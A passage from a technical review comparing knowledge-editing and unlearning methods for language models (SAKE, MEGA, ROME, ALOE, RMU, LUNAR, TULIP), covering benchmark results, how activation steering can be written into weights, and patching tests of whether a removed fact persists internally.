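An oddly worded paraphrase might produce the state $(7,4)$, two standard deviations from the source mean. Adding the difference of the means moves it to $(7,0)$, which is four standard deviations from the target mean. The model's state would rarely be that far from the mean when it is about to output "Paris". The map instead moves the original state to $(5,0)$, only two standard deviations from the target mean.

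Scialanga and colleagues compared the map with a constant vector on 2,000 CounterFact edits. In GPT-2 XL, the vector produced the new answer for 85% of the original prompts but only 35% of paraphrases. The map raised these figures to 97% and 85%. In Llama-2-7B, it raised the figure for paraphrases from 41% to 82%. On one kind of two-step question, which tests the implications of an edit, the map raised the score only from 47.9% to 50.0% in GPT-2 XL, but from 20.8% to 44.3% in Llama-2-7B.

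SAKE's covariance estimates are rough, though, because about 100 sentences cannot determine the 1,600-by-1,600 covariance matrix of GPT-2 XL's hidden states. SAKE relies on regularisation to make the calculation possible. The map therefore probably acts much like an added vector in most directions and corrects the spread only in the few directions along which the sample varies.

### How MEGA chooses its layers

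SAKE uses the last layer by default. In *The Anatomy of an Edit*, Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026) looked for a better way to choose a layer. Hase and colleagues had shown that causal tracing of the unedited model is a poor guide to where edits work. Cao and colleagues instead examined models after a successful edit to see which components had begun to favour the new answer.

They measured how much each attention or feed-forward output $c$ raises the log-probability of an answer $y$ when it joins the residual stream $h$, then compared the edited model with the original:

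$$C(y) = \log \frac{p(y \mid h + c)}{p(y \mid h)}, \qquad \Delta C(y) = C_{\text{edited model}}(y) - C_{\text{original model}}(y)$$

If attention at layer 30 doubles the probability of "Paris" in the edited model but had no effect on it before the edit, $\Delta C$ for "Paris" is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. The probabilities come from the logit lens.

The analysis covered four editing methods: ROME; MEMIT, which extends ROME by spreading many edits over several layers; ordinary fine-tuning; and IKE, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and puts the new fact in the prompt with worked examples. The results were similar for all four. Attention in the middle and late layers contributed most to promoting the new object, while attention and feed-forward networks together suppressed the old one in the middle layers. Feed-forward networks added a little support for the new object in Llama-2-7B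 and almost none in GPT-2 XL.

This agreement is partly expected, because Cao and colleagues measured contributions at the last token of the prompt. ROME changes what a feed-forward network retrieves at the subject's position, and only attention can carry the result from there to the last token. IKE puts the new answer in the prompt, and attention has to copy it. So attention would look important at the last token wherever the edit took effect. The scores also measure what each component adds, without testing the effect of removing it.

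MEGA (Mechanism-Guided Activation steering) uses the same kind of map as SAKE, but fits one at each of a range of layers. Each map is fitted between source and target states at the last token, after compressing them to 512 dimensions for stability. MEGA then steers the residual stream right after the layer adds its attention output, using the same gate as SAKE. On CounterFact, Cao and colleagues used layers 15 to 40 of the 48 in GPT-2 XL and layers 13 to 31 of the 32 in Llama-2-7B, counting from 0.

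Their comparisons of different layers only partly support the choice. When they steered the attention output alone in GPT-2 XL, the middle layers clearly mattered:

| Layers steered in GPT-2 XL | Accuracy, attention output only | Accuracy, residual stream after attention |
|---|---|---|
| 0–25 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| 15–40 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 31–47 | 0.23 | 1.00 |

But MEGA steers the residual stream after attention, where steering the last 17 layers worked as well as steering the recommended range. Steering feed-forward outputs never gave an accuracy above 0.05 on CounterFact with this model.

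### CounterFact

Cao and colleagues compared the methods on 120 CounterFact edits, restoring the original model after each one. *Accuracy* is the share of edits for which the model gives the new object on the original prompt. *Generalisation* is the same share on paraphrases of that prompt. *Specificity* measures how often the model keeps its original behaviour on unrelated prompts.

Two further tests, DI and DII, use prompts that contain the new answer followed by a challenge to it. In DI, the challenge is that this answer must be wrong and the correct one is something else. The DII prompt names the old answer and includes arguments for it, along with an apology that appears to concede the point. To pass either test, the model must still give the new answer.

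| Model and method | Accuracy | Generalisation | Specificity | DI | DII |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| GPT-2 XL, SAKE | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEGA | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-2-7B, ROME | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| Llama-2-7B, MEMIT | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.12 | 0.54 |
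| Llama-2-7B, SAKE | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Llama-2-7B, MEGA | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

On GPT-2 XL, SAKE averages 0.93 over all five measures and ROME averages 0.62. Nearly all of that gap comes from the doubt tests, since both average 0.89 on the first three measures. On Llama-2-7B, MEMIT averages 0.92 on those three, compared with 0.88 for SAKE and 0.93 for MEGA. With 120 edits, the difference between 0.99 and 1.00 is a single edit.

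SAKE resists doubt largely because of where it acts. After the model has processed the objection and adjusted its prediction, the map moves the final state to where it would be if the next word were the new answer. Scialanga and colleagues found that even a crude steering vector with the same gate scored about 81% on both tests in GPT-2 XL, so the position of the intervention probably matters more than the map itself. An instruction in the prompt is far weaker because the objection can override it, and IKE, which relies on the prompt, scored 0.06 and 0.01 on GPT-2 XL.

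The doubt tests are also easier than they seem, because both prompts contain the new object and a model can pass by repeating it. When Cao and colleagues steered attention in layers 0 to 25 of GPT-2 XL, compressing the states to 128 dimensions, the new answer appeared on only 16% of the original prompts, yet the DI score was 1.00. A high DI score therefore does not show that an edit worked. Failing DI does not show that the old fact came back either, because any answer other than the new one counts as a failure.

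### Popular

The Popular set is the part of the RippleEdits benchmark that covers well-known subjects, and it tests whether the consequences of an edit follow. Suppose an edit gives the musician Prince a different sibling. *Compositionality I* tests whether the model gives the new sibling's profession when asked for the profession of Prince's sibling. *Compositionality II* uses questions that refer to Prince indirectly, such as "Who is the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records?" *Subject aliasing* uses another name for Prince. *Relation specificity* checks that other facts about him, such as who his mother is, stay the same.

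Cao and colleagues chose 120 of the set's 885 edits so that both kinds of composition were well represented.

| Model and method | Accuracy | Comp. I | Comp. II | Relation specificity | Aliasing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 0.96 | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| GPT-2 XL, SAKE | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEGA | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
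| Llama-2-7B, ROME | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Llama-2-7B, MEMIT | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Llama-2-7B, SAKE | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.39 |
| Llama-2-7B, MEGA | 0.82 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.42 |

SAKE produced the new answer for fewer than half of the edits on either model, while ROME did so for nearly all of them. On Llama-2-7B, ROME also had the best average. Steering was clearly better only on Compositionality II, where the weight editors scored close to zero.

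A likely cause of SAKE's low accuracy is that it uses one map for sentences with different answers. For GPT-2 XL, Scialanga and colleagues fitted the map to 100 paraphrases and 50 states from implications, most of them slightly perturbed copies. The paraphrases should all end with the new sibling's name, but the implications should end with a profession or something else. Fitting both groups together pulls the target mean away from the new name. Accuracy could also be lower because the gate misses some prompts.

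The averages in this table are hard to interpret because they may combine scores that cover different sets of edits. One variant that steered only feed-forward outputs installed 2% of the edits in GPT-2 XL but still scored 1.00 on aliasing, so the aliasing score probably covers only successful edits. The composition scores may do so too. If so, SAKE's 0.60 on Compositionality I describes only the minority of edits that worked, while the accuracy it is averaged with covers a different set.

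Relation specificity helps show whether a gate can separate one fact about a subject from the others. SAKE scored only 0.38 and 0.48 on the two models, so its gate probably fires on many questions about the same person that are unrelated to the edit. Weight editors have similar trouble. Scialanga and colleagues reported higher scores for SAKE, 58% and 57%, and suspected that inconsistencies in the dataset partly explain the shortfall on this benchmark.

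The two groups' results differ more sharply on Compositionality I for Llama-2-7B, where SAKE scored 44% in the original study and 13% in the later one. The original study used about 50 implications for each edit on this model, while Cao and colleagues describe using ten, plus noisy copies. That may explain the difference. If so, SAKE depends heavily on the quality of the sentences someone writes for it.

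### Many edits, newer models and newer editors

GPT-2 XL dates from 2019 and Llama-2-7B from 2023. Both groups also tested steering one fact at a time, which is not how a company would maintain a model. The original comparison with MEMIT was uneven because Scialanga and colleagues applied all 2,000 MEMIT edits at once but reset the model between edits for ROME. MEMIT's accuracy on Llama-2-7B was 74% in their study and 100% when Cao and colleagues made one edit at a time.

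*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests SAKE on slightly newer models, with edits that accumulate. On 839 edits from Popular, SAKE gave the new answer 98.5% of the time on Qwen2.5-1.5B, 99.2% on GPT-J and 99.1% on Llama 3 8B. These figures are more than double what Cao and colleagues found. The models differ, and Huang and colleagues gave every method an extra set of related facts for each edit, but neither difference obviously explains so large a gap. SAKE's accuracy on this benchmark remains uncertain until someone runs both protocols on the same model.

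Older weight editors get worse as edits accumulate because each change adds to the damage. Huang and colleagues found that after 2,000 CounterFact edits, ROME made the new object more probable than the old one in only 53 to 62% of cases, depending on the model. SAKE, which keeps its edits separate, achieved 98 to 100%. But AlphaEdit, a newer weight editor that restricts its changes to directions that should not affect other stored knowledge, achieved 98 to 99%. In *EvoEdit* (2025), AlphaEdit scored 99.5% on GPT-2 XL, compared with 54.6% for ROME. The SAKE and MEGA papers did not include AlphaEdit in their original comparisons.

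Huang and colleagues' own weight editor, JNO, did better than SAKE on related facts. On Popular with Llama 3 8B, it answered 58% of two-step questions correctly, compared with 49% for SAKE. It also scored higher on relation specificity, at 72% compared with 59%. It gave the new answer 96% of the time, slightly less often than SAKE, partly because it skips edits that look likely to cause damage.

Near-perfect scores in this field call for some caution because evaluators often use teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct earlier tokens of the answer so that it never has to build on its own mistakes. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) reports that every method it tested did worse when the model had to generate the answer itself, and that scores fell the most for weak methods. Teacher forcing doesn't help with single-token answers, so short answers are less affected.

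### Does the old fact still form upstream?

For SAKE, the design settles the question. Scialanga and colleagues write the original model as $f = W \circ T$, where $T$ is the whole transformer and $W$ is the output matrix. The edited model is

$$f^*(x) = W\big(m(T(x))\big)$$

The map acts on the result of $T(x)$, after every layer has run as it would without the edit. If the unedited model retrieves "Seattle" at the Space Needle's position and carries it to the end of the prompt, the edited model does too. SAKE then changes the finished prediction; in this report's terms, it withholds the old answer and replaces it with a new one.

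The mapped state is the output of the final layer, which goes only to the output matrix and is never read by attention. The edit can therefore influence later words in an answer only through the words already produced. After writing "Paris", the model can read that word, but its internal states for "Space Needle" still reflect the original fact. A longer answer might drift back to Seattle, which benchmarks of short completions would rarely reveal.

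This also limits what SAKE's scores on two-step questions can show, because no layers remain after the edit in which the model could combine the new fact with others. The model correctly answers a question about the profession of Prince's new sibling only if the map, fitted on sentences about implications, happens to produce a state that gives the right answer.

MEGA could do more, because on GPT-2 XL it starts at layer 15. Meng and colleagues' causal tracing suggested that attention carries the object to the last token around layer 32 of that model, so MEGA may overwrite the old object as it arrives. But MEGA fits its maps to states at the end of the prompt, so the model probably still retrieves the old object at the subject's position.

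Steering a single layer of GPT-2 XL worked better at later layers. Accuracy was 0.01 at layer 15, 0.03 at layer 20, 0.18 at layer 25 and 0.63 at layer 30, while SAKE reached 0.99 at the last layer. If steering had prevented the old fact from forming, an early intervention should have worked at least as well as a late one. A simpler explanation is that attention keeps bringing in the old answer after an early intervention, and a late one overrides it. Early steering may also have failed because the target states at layer 20 contain little of the new answer.

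Cao and colleagues analysed only fine-tuning, ROME, MEMIT and IKE. They did not examine steered models, though doing so could have distinguished between these explanations. Their finding that the middle layers suppress the old fact therefore applies to those four methods and not to MEGA.

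## Can a change to activations be written into the weights?

The steering methods above need code that changes activations every time the model runs. Sometimes a small change to the weights can replace this code with exactly the same effect. Other methods use the steered hidden states as a training target and adjust the weights until the model produces similar states without steering.

### A constant vector is a bias term

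A feed-forward network ends by multiplying its internal activations $z$ by a matrix $W$. In some models it then adds a fixed vector $b$, called a bias. If a developer adds $c\,v$ to the residual stream after this layer, at every token position, the hidden state becomes

$$h^{(l-1)} + a^{(l)} + (Wz + b) + c\,v \;=\; h^{(l-1)} + a^{(l)} + Wz + (b + c\,v)$$

Changing the bias from $b$ to $b + c\,v$ gives the same state as adding $c\,v$ to the activations, so everything the model computes from that state is also the same. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this to describe steering and fine-tuning with one formula, in which fine-tuning can change both the weight matrix $W$ and $b$, while a steering vector changes only $b$. In GPT-2 XL, $v$ has 1,600 numbers and $W$ has about 10 million. Llama models have no bias terms, as *Stealth edits to large language models* (2024) notes,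 so a developer would have to add one to write in the vector this way.

The equivalence holds only for steering without a gate. A bias affects every token of every prompt, so it has the same side effects as a vector that is always on. Xu and colleagues also found that the form of the change made little difference to the trade-off between strength and quality. When they increased the strength of steering vectors and of two kinds of weight change in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the target concept always became more pronounced and then levelled off, while the model's ability to write coherent, relevant text was best near zero strength and declined from there. They tested personality traits and general concepts, not facts.

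### Projection folds into the matrices

Apart from any biases, each term in the residual stream, from the token's embedding onwards, is a matrix times some input, so $h = \sum_j W_j z_j$. Projecting out a direction $v$ of length one then gives

$$(I - vv^\top)\,h = \sum_j \big[(I - vv^\top)\,W_j\big]\,z_j$$

A developer can therefore multiply every matrix that writes to the residual stream by $(I - vv^\top)$ once, and do the same to any biases. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (Glass, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) lists these matrices as the token embeddings, the output matrix of each attention layer and the second matrix of each feed-forward network. Using $(I - a\,vv^\top)$, with $a$ between 0 and 1, weakens the direction $v$ without removing it.

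This weight edit matches a projection applied throughout the network. A projection at layer 15 alone has no equivalent edit of this kind, because changing the matrices in the first 15 layers would also change what those layers pass to one another.

Only some of the methods described earlier can be written into the weights. SAKE's map $m(h) = Ah + b$ acts just before the output matrix $W$, and $W(Ah + b) = (WA)h + Wb$, so without its gate the map is equivalent to replacing $W$ with $WA$ and adding a bias $Wb$. Without the gate, however, it would alter every answer the model gives. GUARD-IT's rotation can't be folded into a matrix even without the gate, because restoring the state's length means dividing by a number that depends on the state.

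### ROME as a gated steering vector

The effect of a ROME edit depends on the input. Meng and colleagues use the key-value view of feed-forward networks. Their key is the vector of internal activations that enters the second matrix, and their value is the matrix's output. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME first computes a key $k_*$ for the subject by averaging the activations at the last token of "Space Needle" when various short random texts precede the name.

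It then finds a value $v_*$ by optimisation. Used as the network's output at that token, $v_*$ should make "Paris" likely while leaving the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a" nearly unchanged. The edited matrix is

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

where $C$ describes how keys vary across a sample of Wikipedia text. Among all matrices that return $v_*$ for $k_*$, this one disturbs the other stored values least, as measured by squared error.

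Multiplying the edited matrix by an arbitrary key $k$ shows what it does to other inputs:

$$\hat W k = Wk + g(k)\,(v_* - Wk_*), \qquad g(k) = \frac{k_*^\top C^{-1} k}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}$$

The first term is the original output. The second is a fixed vector, the new value minus the old one, multiplied by a gate, which is a number that depends on the input. The edit therefore builds a gated steering vector into the matrix. When the key is exactly $k_*$, the gate equals 1 and the layer outputs $v_*$.

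Suppose keys have two components, the first usually larger, so that $C$ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If $k_* = (2,2)$, then $C^{-1}k_* = (0.5, 2)$ and the denominator is 5. Another landmark with the key $(2,0)$ shares only the first component with $k_*$, and its gate is 0.2 instead of the 0.5 it would be without $C$. A key of $(0,2)$ has a gate of 0.8, and $(2,-1)$ has a gate of $-0.2$, which pushes the output slightly in the opposite direction.

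Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, turn steering vectors into weight edits of this form. Each edit adds $\lambda\,u k^\top$ to a component's matrix $W$, where $u$ is the steering direction and $k$ determines which inputs trigger the edit. They show that $k$ best matches what the component already does when it is proportional to $W^\top u$. The edit's effect on each input is then proportional to how much the component would have written along $u$, as in projection. Steer2Edit chooses a separate strength for each component and leaves many unchanged. Its tests covered safety, truthfulness and reasoning length, but not fact suppression.

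### What a threshold adds

ROME's gate is linear in the key, so it can't add the full vector for every rewording of a question and none of it for everything else. If a key partly resembles the Space Needle's, the gate adds part of the vector. The gate is zero only for keys at right angles to $C^{-1}k_*$.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Efficient, Scalable, and Continual Knowledge Editing with Basis-Level Representation Fine-Tuning*, proved a related result for a method that applies one linear update, plus a constant, to selected hidden states. They assumed that a state can move a certain distance and still convey the same fact. To change the answer for every state within that distance of the edited one, the update must be large and nearly uniform across them. A linear update can't shrink sharply beyond that region, so it also corrupts unrelated states just outside it if they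 tolerate little movement. The theorem doesn't apply to states far from the edited one. To address this problem, they multiply each direction of the update by a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on the input.

A threshold gives a sharper boundary. Li, Xu and Xu (2026), in *ALOE*, add a gated vector for each edit to one feed-forward layer, with the gate

$$g(k) = \phi\big(\alpha\,(s^\top \bar k - \tau)\big)$$

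Here $\bar k$ is the layer's input scaled to length one, $s$ is a learned direction, $\tau$ is the threshold and $\alpha$ sets how abruptly the gate opens. The function $\phi$ rises from 0 to 1 and is exactly 0 for low inputs. The training examples include questions about the same subject with a different relation, such as a person's employer when the edit concerns their birthplace. GUARD-IT's gate is weak at telling such questions apart. Using the learned representation to pick the right request over 16 others about the same subject succeeded 86% of the time, compared with 31% for raw activations.

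In tests of 839 to 1,301 edits on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, ALOE produced at least 95.5% of the new answers and kept at least 98.1% of unrelated outputs stable. AlphaEdit, which has no threshold, gave the new answer to 81% of reworded CounterFact questions on Llama 3.1 8B, but its stability score was 0.33. ROME's stability score on Qwen3-8B was at most 0.20. Removing the step that sets ALOE's thresholds lowered stability by 96.5 points, so most of the protection for unrelated outputs comes from that step.

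However, ALOE's gates often fail to open when a request is reworded. They opened to 0.86 on average for the original requests but to 0.06 for reworded ones, and the model gave the new answer to only 22 to 47% of reworded questions. The edited layer is also no longer an ordinary matrix, so running the model requires slightly different code.

Linear gates do more harm when a developer suppresses many facts. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Editing as Unlearning*, used weight editors to replace Llama-2-7B's answers to 40 factual questions with refusals. ROME reduced overlap with the correct answers to 0.01, but overlap on questions the model should still answer fell to 0.04, so it could barely answer those either. AlphaEdit reduced the first overlap to 0.08 and left the second at 0.69. ROME and MEMIT did much better when the researchers merged several questions into one edit with a shared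 refusal, probably because fewer edits meant less leakage.

### Training towards a random vector

The remaining methods change weights by training, but they define the goal in terms of activations. Li et al. (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced RMU together with the test questions on hazardous knowledge. RMU chooses a layer $l$ and a random vector $u$ of length one, and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}} = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\big\|h^{(l)} - c\,u\big\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\big\|h^{(l)} - h^{(l)}_{\text{orig}}\big\|^2$$

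The first term moves hidden states on forget-set text to the point $c\,u$. The second keeps states on other text near their original values, and $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ balance the two. Training updates only layer $l$ and the two layers before it.

RMU moves the hidden states for the forget set towards one point, as *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) emphasises, whereas a steering vector preserves the differences between states. RMU therefore destroys much more than the fact. A model that had never read the forget set would still have normal hidden states when asked about it. After RMU, a model may produce strings of numbers and repeated words, or it may still give the old answer if training didn't move the state far enough.

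### Training towards not knowing

LUNAR uses a more meaningful target. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection*, collect prompts that the model already declines to answer, either harmful requests or questions about things that don't exist. They subtract the mean activation on the forget set from the mean on these prompts, which gives a steering vector $r$. Training then teaches one feed-forward layer to add this vector on forget-set prompts only:

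$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LUNAR}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\big\|m - (m_{\text{orig}} + c\,r)\big\| + \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\big\|m - m_{\text{orig}}\big\|$$

where $m$ is the layer's output. Only the layer's second matrix changes. With squared errors this is ordinary linear regression, and Shen and colleagues derive an exact solution. When the regularisation $\lambda$ is small and $c = 1$, the solution adds almost exactly $g(z)\,r$ to the layer's output, with

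$$g(z) = z^\top\big(Z^\top Z + \lambda I\big)^{-1}\sum_{i \in \text{forget}} z_i$$

where the rows of $Z$ are the layer's inputs on the forget and retain texts. Apart from its scale, this is ROME's gate with the forget set in place of the Space Needle. The regression tries to make $g$ equal 1 on forget-set tokens and 0 on the rest. LUNAR therefore has a linear gate as well, at least in its exact form. Shen and colleagues usually train the matrix by gradient descent, which takes less computation than inverting a large matrix.

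The LUNAR paper reports tests on PISTOL, a set of invented contracts between invented companies. When asked for the effective date of a forgotten contract, the model replied that it couldn't determine the date and named both companies. The paper's error score combines word overlap with the forgotten answers and lost overlap on the retained ones, so lower is better. On Llama-2-7B, LUNAR scored 7.8, compared with 58.6 for RMU. A model retrained without the contract scored 34.1, worse than LUNAR, presumably because it guessed and its guesses shared words with the correct answers. The score therefore rewards refusing and is a poor measure of whether the model resembles one that never saw the contract.

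### Training away from the answer

RMU and LUNAR both act at layers chosen for the whole forget set. Kim and colleagues designed TULIP after their hijacking experiment showed that answers form at different layers for different inputs. Finding the exact layer takes a retain-only model, so TULIP estimates it with the logit lens. For each answer token $t$, it takes the earliest layer $\hat\ell$ from which the lens ranks $t$ first at that layer and every later one. It then trains the model to minimise

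$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\cos^2\!\big(\phi(h^{(\hat\ell)}),\, w_t\big)\Big], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\big\|h^{(l)} - h^{(l)}_{\text{orig}}\big\|^2\Big]$$

with a total loss of $\lambda\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$. Here $\phi$ is the model's final normalisation, $L$ is the number of layers and $w_t$ is the row of the output matrix that scores token $t$. The forget loss is lowest when the state is at right angles to $w_t$, so TULIP trains the model to do what projecting out $w_t$ would do. Its gradient reaches only the layers up to $\hat\ell$. The retain loss covers all layers, because a layer that forms one answer may only be reading out another.

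Kim and colleagues compared the methods on TOFU and PISTOL. The table shows Forget Quality, with utility in brackets. Utility here is the average word overlap between the model's answers and the correct answers to other questions, so it isn't comparable with the TOFU utility scores given earlier.

| Model and forget set | TULIP | LUNAR | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, 20 authors | 0.72 (0.94) | 0.16 (0.87) | 0.04 (0.94) |
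| Llama-3.2-3B, 20 authors | 0.16 (0.88) | 0.37 (0.76) | 0.10 (0.87) |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 20 authors | 0.51 (0.81) | 0.11 (0.55) | 0.03 (0.74) |
| Llama-2-7B, one contract | 0.80 (0.81) | 0.08 (0.87) | 0.01 (0.69) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, one contract | 0.75 (0.87) | 0.08 (0.92) | 0.20 (0.91) |
| Qwen3-4B, one contract | 0.75 (0.91) | 0.28 (0.84) | 0.23 (0.91) |

TULIP scored lower than LUNAR on Forget Quality in the 3B model with 20 authors, though LUNAR damaged utility more. LUNAR kept higher utility on two of the three PISTOL models. On Qwen3-4B, a simple gradient method tied with TULIP at 0.75 and had a utility of 0.81. When the researchers stored the weights of the 8B model, trained to forget 10 authors, in 4 bits, TULIP's Forget Quality fell from 0.89 to 0.30, below LUNAR's 0.45 and RMU's 0.35. At 8 bits, it was 0.92, the best of all the methods.

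The PISTOL results are the most relevant to suppressing one fact among many, because the companies in the forgotten contract also appear in contracts the model must remember. They are also the least certain, because the forget set has only 20 questions. Kim and colleagues chose each method's settings based on its forgetting performance in the first of three runs, which may make all the p-values somewhat too low.

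With a forget set of 10 authors, TULIP scored between 0.42 and 0.89 on the three Llama models. GUARD-IT scored below 0.01 with the same size of forget set and Llama models of the same sizes. This is a large gap in favour of changing the weights, although the two groups trained their models separately. On hazardous cybersecurity questions, TULIP reduced Zephyr-7B's accuracy to 26.7% with an MMLU score of 58.5%, both within half a percentage point of GUARD-IT's results.

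Choosing a layer for each input seems to account for part of TULIP's advantage. When RMU used TULIP's layers with 10 authors, its Forget Quality rose from 0.09 to 0.39 in a single run. TULIP scored 0.997 with the same layers, so its target also matters.

The targets differ in an example from Kim and colleagues, who asked for the name of an invented geology author born in Karachi, whom the original model identified as Hina Ameen. The RMU model still gave that name, and the LUNAR model answered that the name wasn't provided. The TULIP model answered "Anaya Jehangir", the same wrong name that the retain-only model gave. Matching the retain-only model is a success by the usual standard of unlearning, but someone who wants accurate answers would probably prefer LUNAR's reply.

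### What changes when the edit is permanent

A steering vector and the equivalent bias produce identical hidden states on every prompt. If the steered model still computes "Seattle" before the vector is added, so does the model with the new bias. An edit can therefore change the weights without removing the association, and ROME's formula includes the original matrix as one of its two terms. Training can change how the model retrieves the fact, but TULIP's forget loss is computed only at the final position in one layer, so the answer might remain at the subject's tokens.

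Writing the change into the weights leaves users no hook (code that changes activations during a run) to switch off, even if a company publishes the weights. It also removes the need to maintain a separate gate, though a linear gate inside a matrix can still miss a rewording. A written-in projection is fairly durable. When Glass and colleagues fine-tuned five edited models on ordinary data, only 0.4% of the removed component came back on average. The steered behaviour sometimes returned anyway, because fine-tuning changed the models in ways that bypassed the edit.

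The main disadvantage of writing a change into the weights is that it becomes harder to reverse. A company can switch a steering vector off, or use it for only some customers, while running a single copy of the weights. If the vector was added to a bias, subtracting it undoes the change. A developer who kept the term added by a ROME edit can subtract that too, but any later edits will have been calculated for weights that included it. Projecting out a direction can't be undone from the edited weights alone, because many different matrices become identical once that direction is removed.

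Training is harder still to reverse without a copy of the original weights. When Shen and colleagues subtracted LUNAR's vector from the trained models' activations, word overlap with the forgotten answers was at most 0.16 in five models. They think this is because training never fits the shift perfectly, and small errors are enough to stop a model from recalling a precise fact. Even for ordinary knowledge edits, *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) has to fit a separate set of gates to the edited weights to reverse only some of them.

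## How can patching show whether a fact is gone or only hidden?

A retrained model that no longer answers "Seattle" may still compute the city internally. Researchers can test this by patching hidden states from one model into another that is running the same prompt. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) introduced this technique, called cross-model activation patching, to study how models keep track of entities in a text. Later studies applied it to models that were supposed to have forgotten something.

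### Restoring parts of an unlearned model

In *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024) studied which parts of a model are responsible when unlearning appears to work. They retrained Llama-2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B to forget ten well-known concepts each, such as Harry Potter and the Olympic Games. Then they restored parts of the original model, five adjacent layers at a time, and measured how far the original output returned.

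They treated each feed-forward network as a key-value memory, whose output is

$$M = m\,W_V$$

The rows of $W_V$ are value vectors, which store information, and the coefficients $m$ set how much of each vector the network adds. Unlearning could have changed the value vectors, the coefficients or the outputs of attention. Hong and colleagues restored the value vectors by copying weights from the original model, and the coefficients and attention outputs by patching in its activations.

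Their Knowledge Recovery Score compares two errors:

$$\text{KRS} = 1 - \frac{\text{error after restoring}}{\text{error before restoring}}$$

Each error is the mean squared difference from the original model's logits, averaged over 30 generated tokens for each of ten questions about a concept. If restoring a component reduces the error from 4 to 1, the score is 0.75. A score of 1 means the original output has fully returned.

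| What they restored | Recovery score | With the other two components held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Value vectors | Below 0.001 | Very small |
| Attention outputs, middle or late layers | Above 0.3 | About 0.08 (Llama) and 0.2 (OLMo) |
| Coefficients, last two or three layers | 0.8 or more | 0.8 or more |
| Attention outputs and coefficients together | Above 0.9 at the peak | Not applicable |

For the last column, Hong and colleagues reran each test with the other components held at their unlearned values, because restoring attention in one layer also helps later layers compute the right coefficients. Most of the benefit of restoring attention disappeared, but the benefit of restoring the late coefficients remained.

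They concluded that retraining leaves the stored knowledge nearly untouched and changes how the model retrieves it. The first two kinds of evidence are consistent with each other. Restoring the value vectors has no effect, and the unlearned model's own value vectors work again when weighted by the right coefficients.

But the restored coefficients came from a model that still stored the fact. That model has usually finished retrieving the fact by the last few layers, so its coefficients there may already encode the answer. Given these coefficients, a model never trained on Harry Potter might also produce the right words, much as the retain-only model completed unfamiliar facts in Kim and colleagues' hijacking experiment. Hong and colleagues had no retain-only model to compare with, so their results show that the late layers can still express the answer, but not that the unlearned model can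 still retrieve it.

### The Unlearning Depth Score

Lee and colleagues patch in the other direction, inserting hidden states from the unlearned model into the original model, which knows the fact. If the original model can still produce the answer from those states, they must have kept some useful information. Their Unlearning Depth Score measures this on a scale from 0 (intact) to 1 (erased to the level of a retain-only model).

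Lee and colleagues use teacher forcing and measure only the part of the answer that states the fact. In "The author's full name is Hsiao Yun-Hwa", they measure only the name, because a model can predict the opening words without knowing the author. They patch the whole residual stream, one layer at a time, at the positions from which the model predicts the tokens that state the fact.

The first stage sets a baseline. The donor is a retain-only model, and the loss at layer $l$ is the average fall in the log-probability of the answer's $T$ tokens:

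$$\Delta^{(1)}_l = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(s_t - s^{(1)}_{t,l}\right)$$

$s_t$ is the original model's log-probability for token $t$ without a patch, and $s^{(1)}_{t,l}$ is the value after the patch. A large loss means that the original model's state at that layer contained some information about the fact, and the retain-only model's state lacks that information.

In early layers the loss is often close to zero, because the answer has not yet reached these positions and the recipient can still add it in later layers. The score therefore counts only layers where $\Delta^{(1)}_l$ exceeds 0.05. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama model used for most of the tests, this leaves about 11 of the 16 layers for a typical question. Six of the 400 questions have no such layer and are excluded.

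The second stage repeats the procedure with the unlearned model as the donor, which gives a loss $\Delta^{(2)}_l$. The erasure ratio divides this loss by the baseline and limits the result to the range from 0 to 1:

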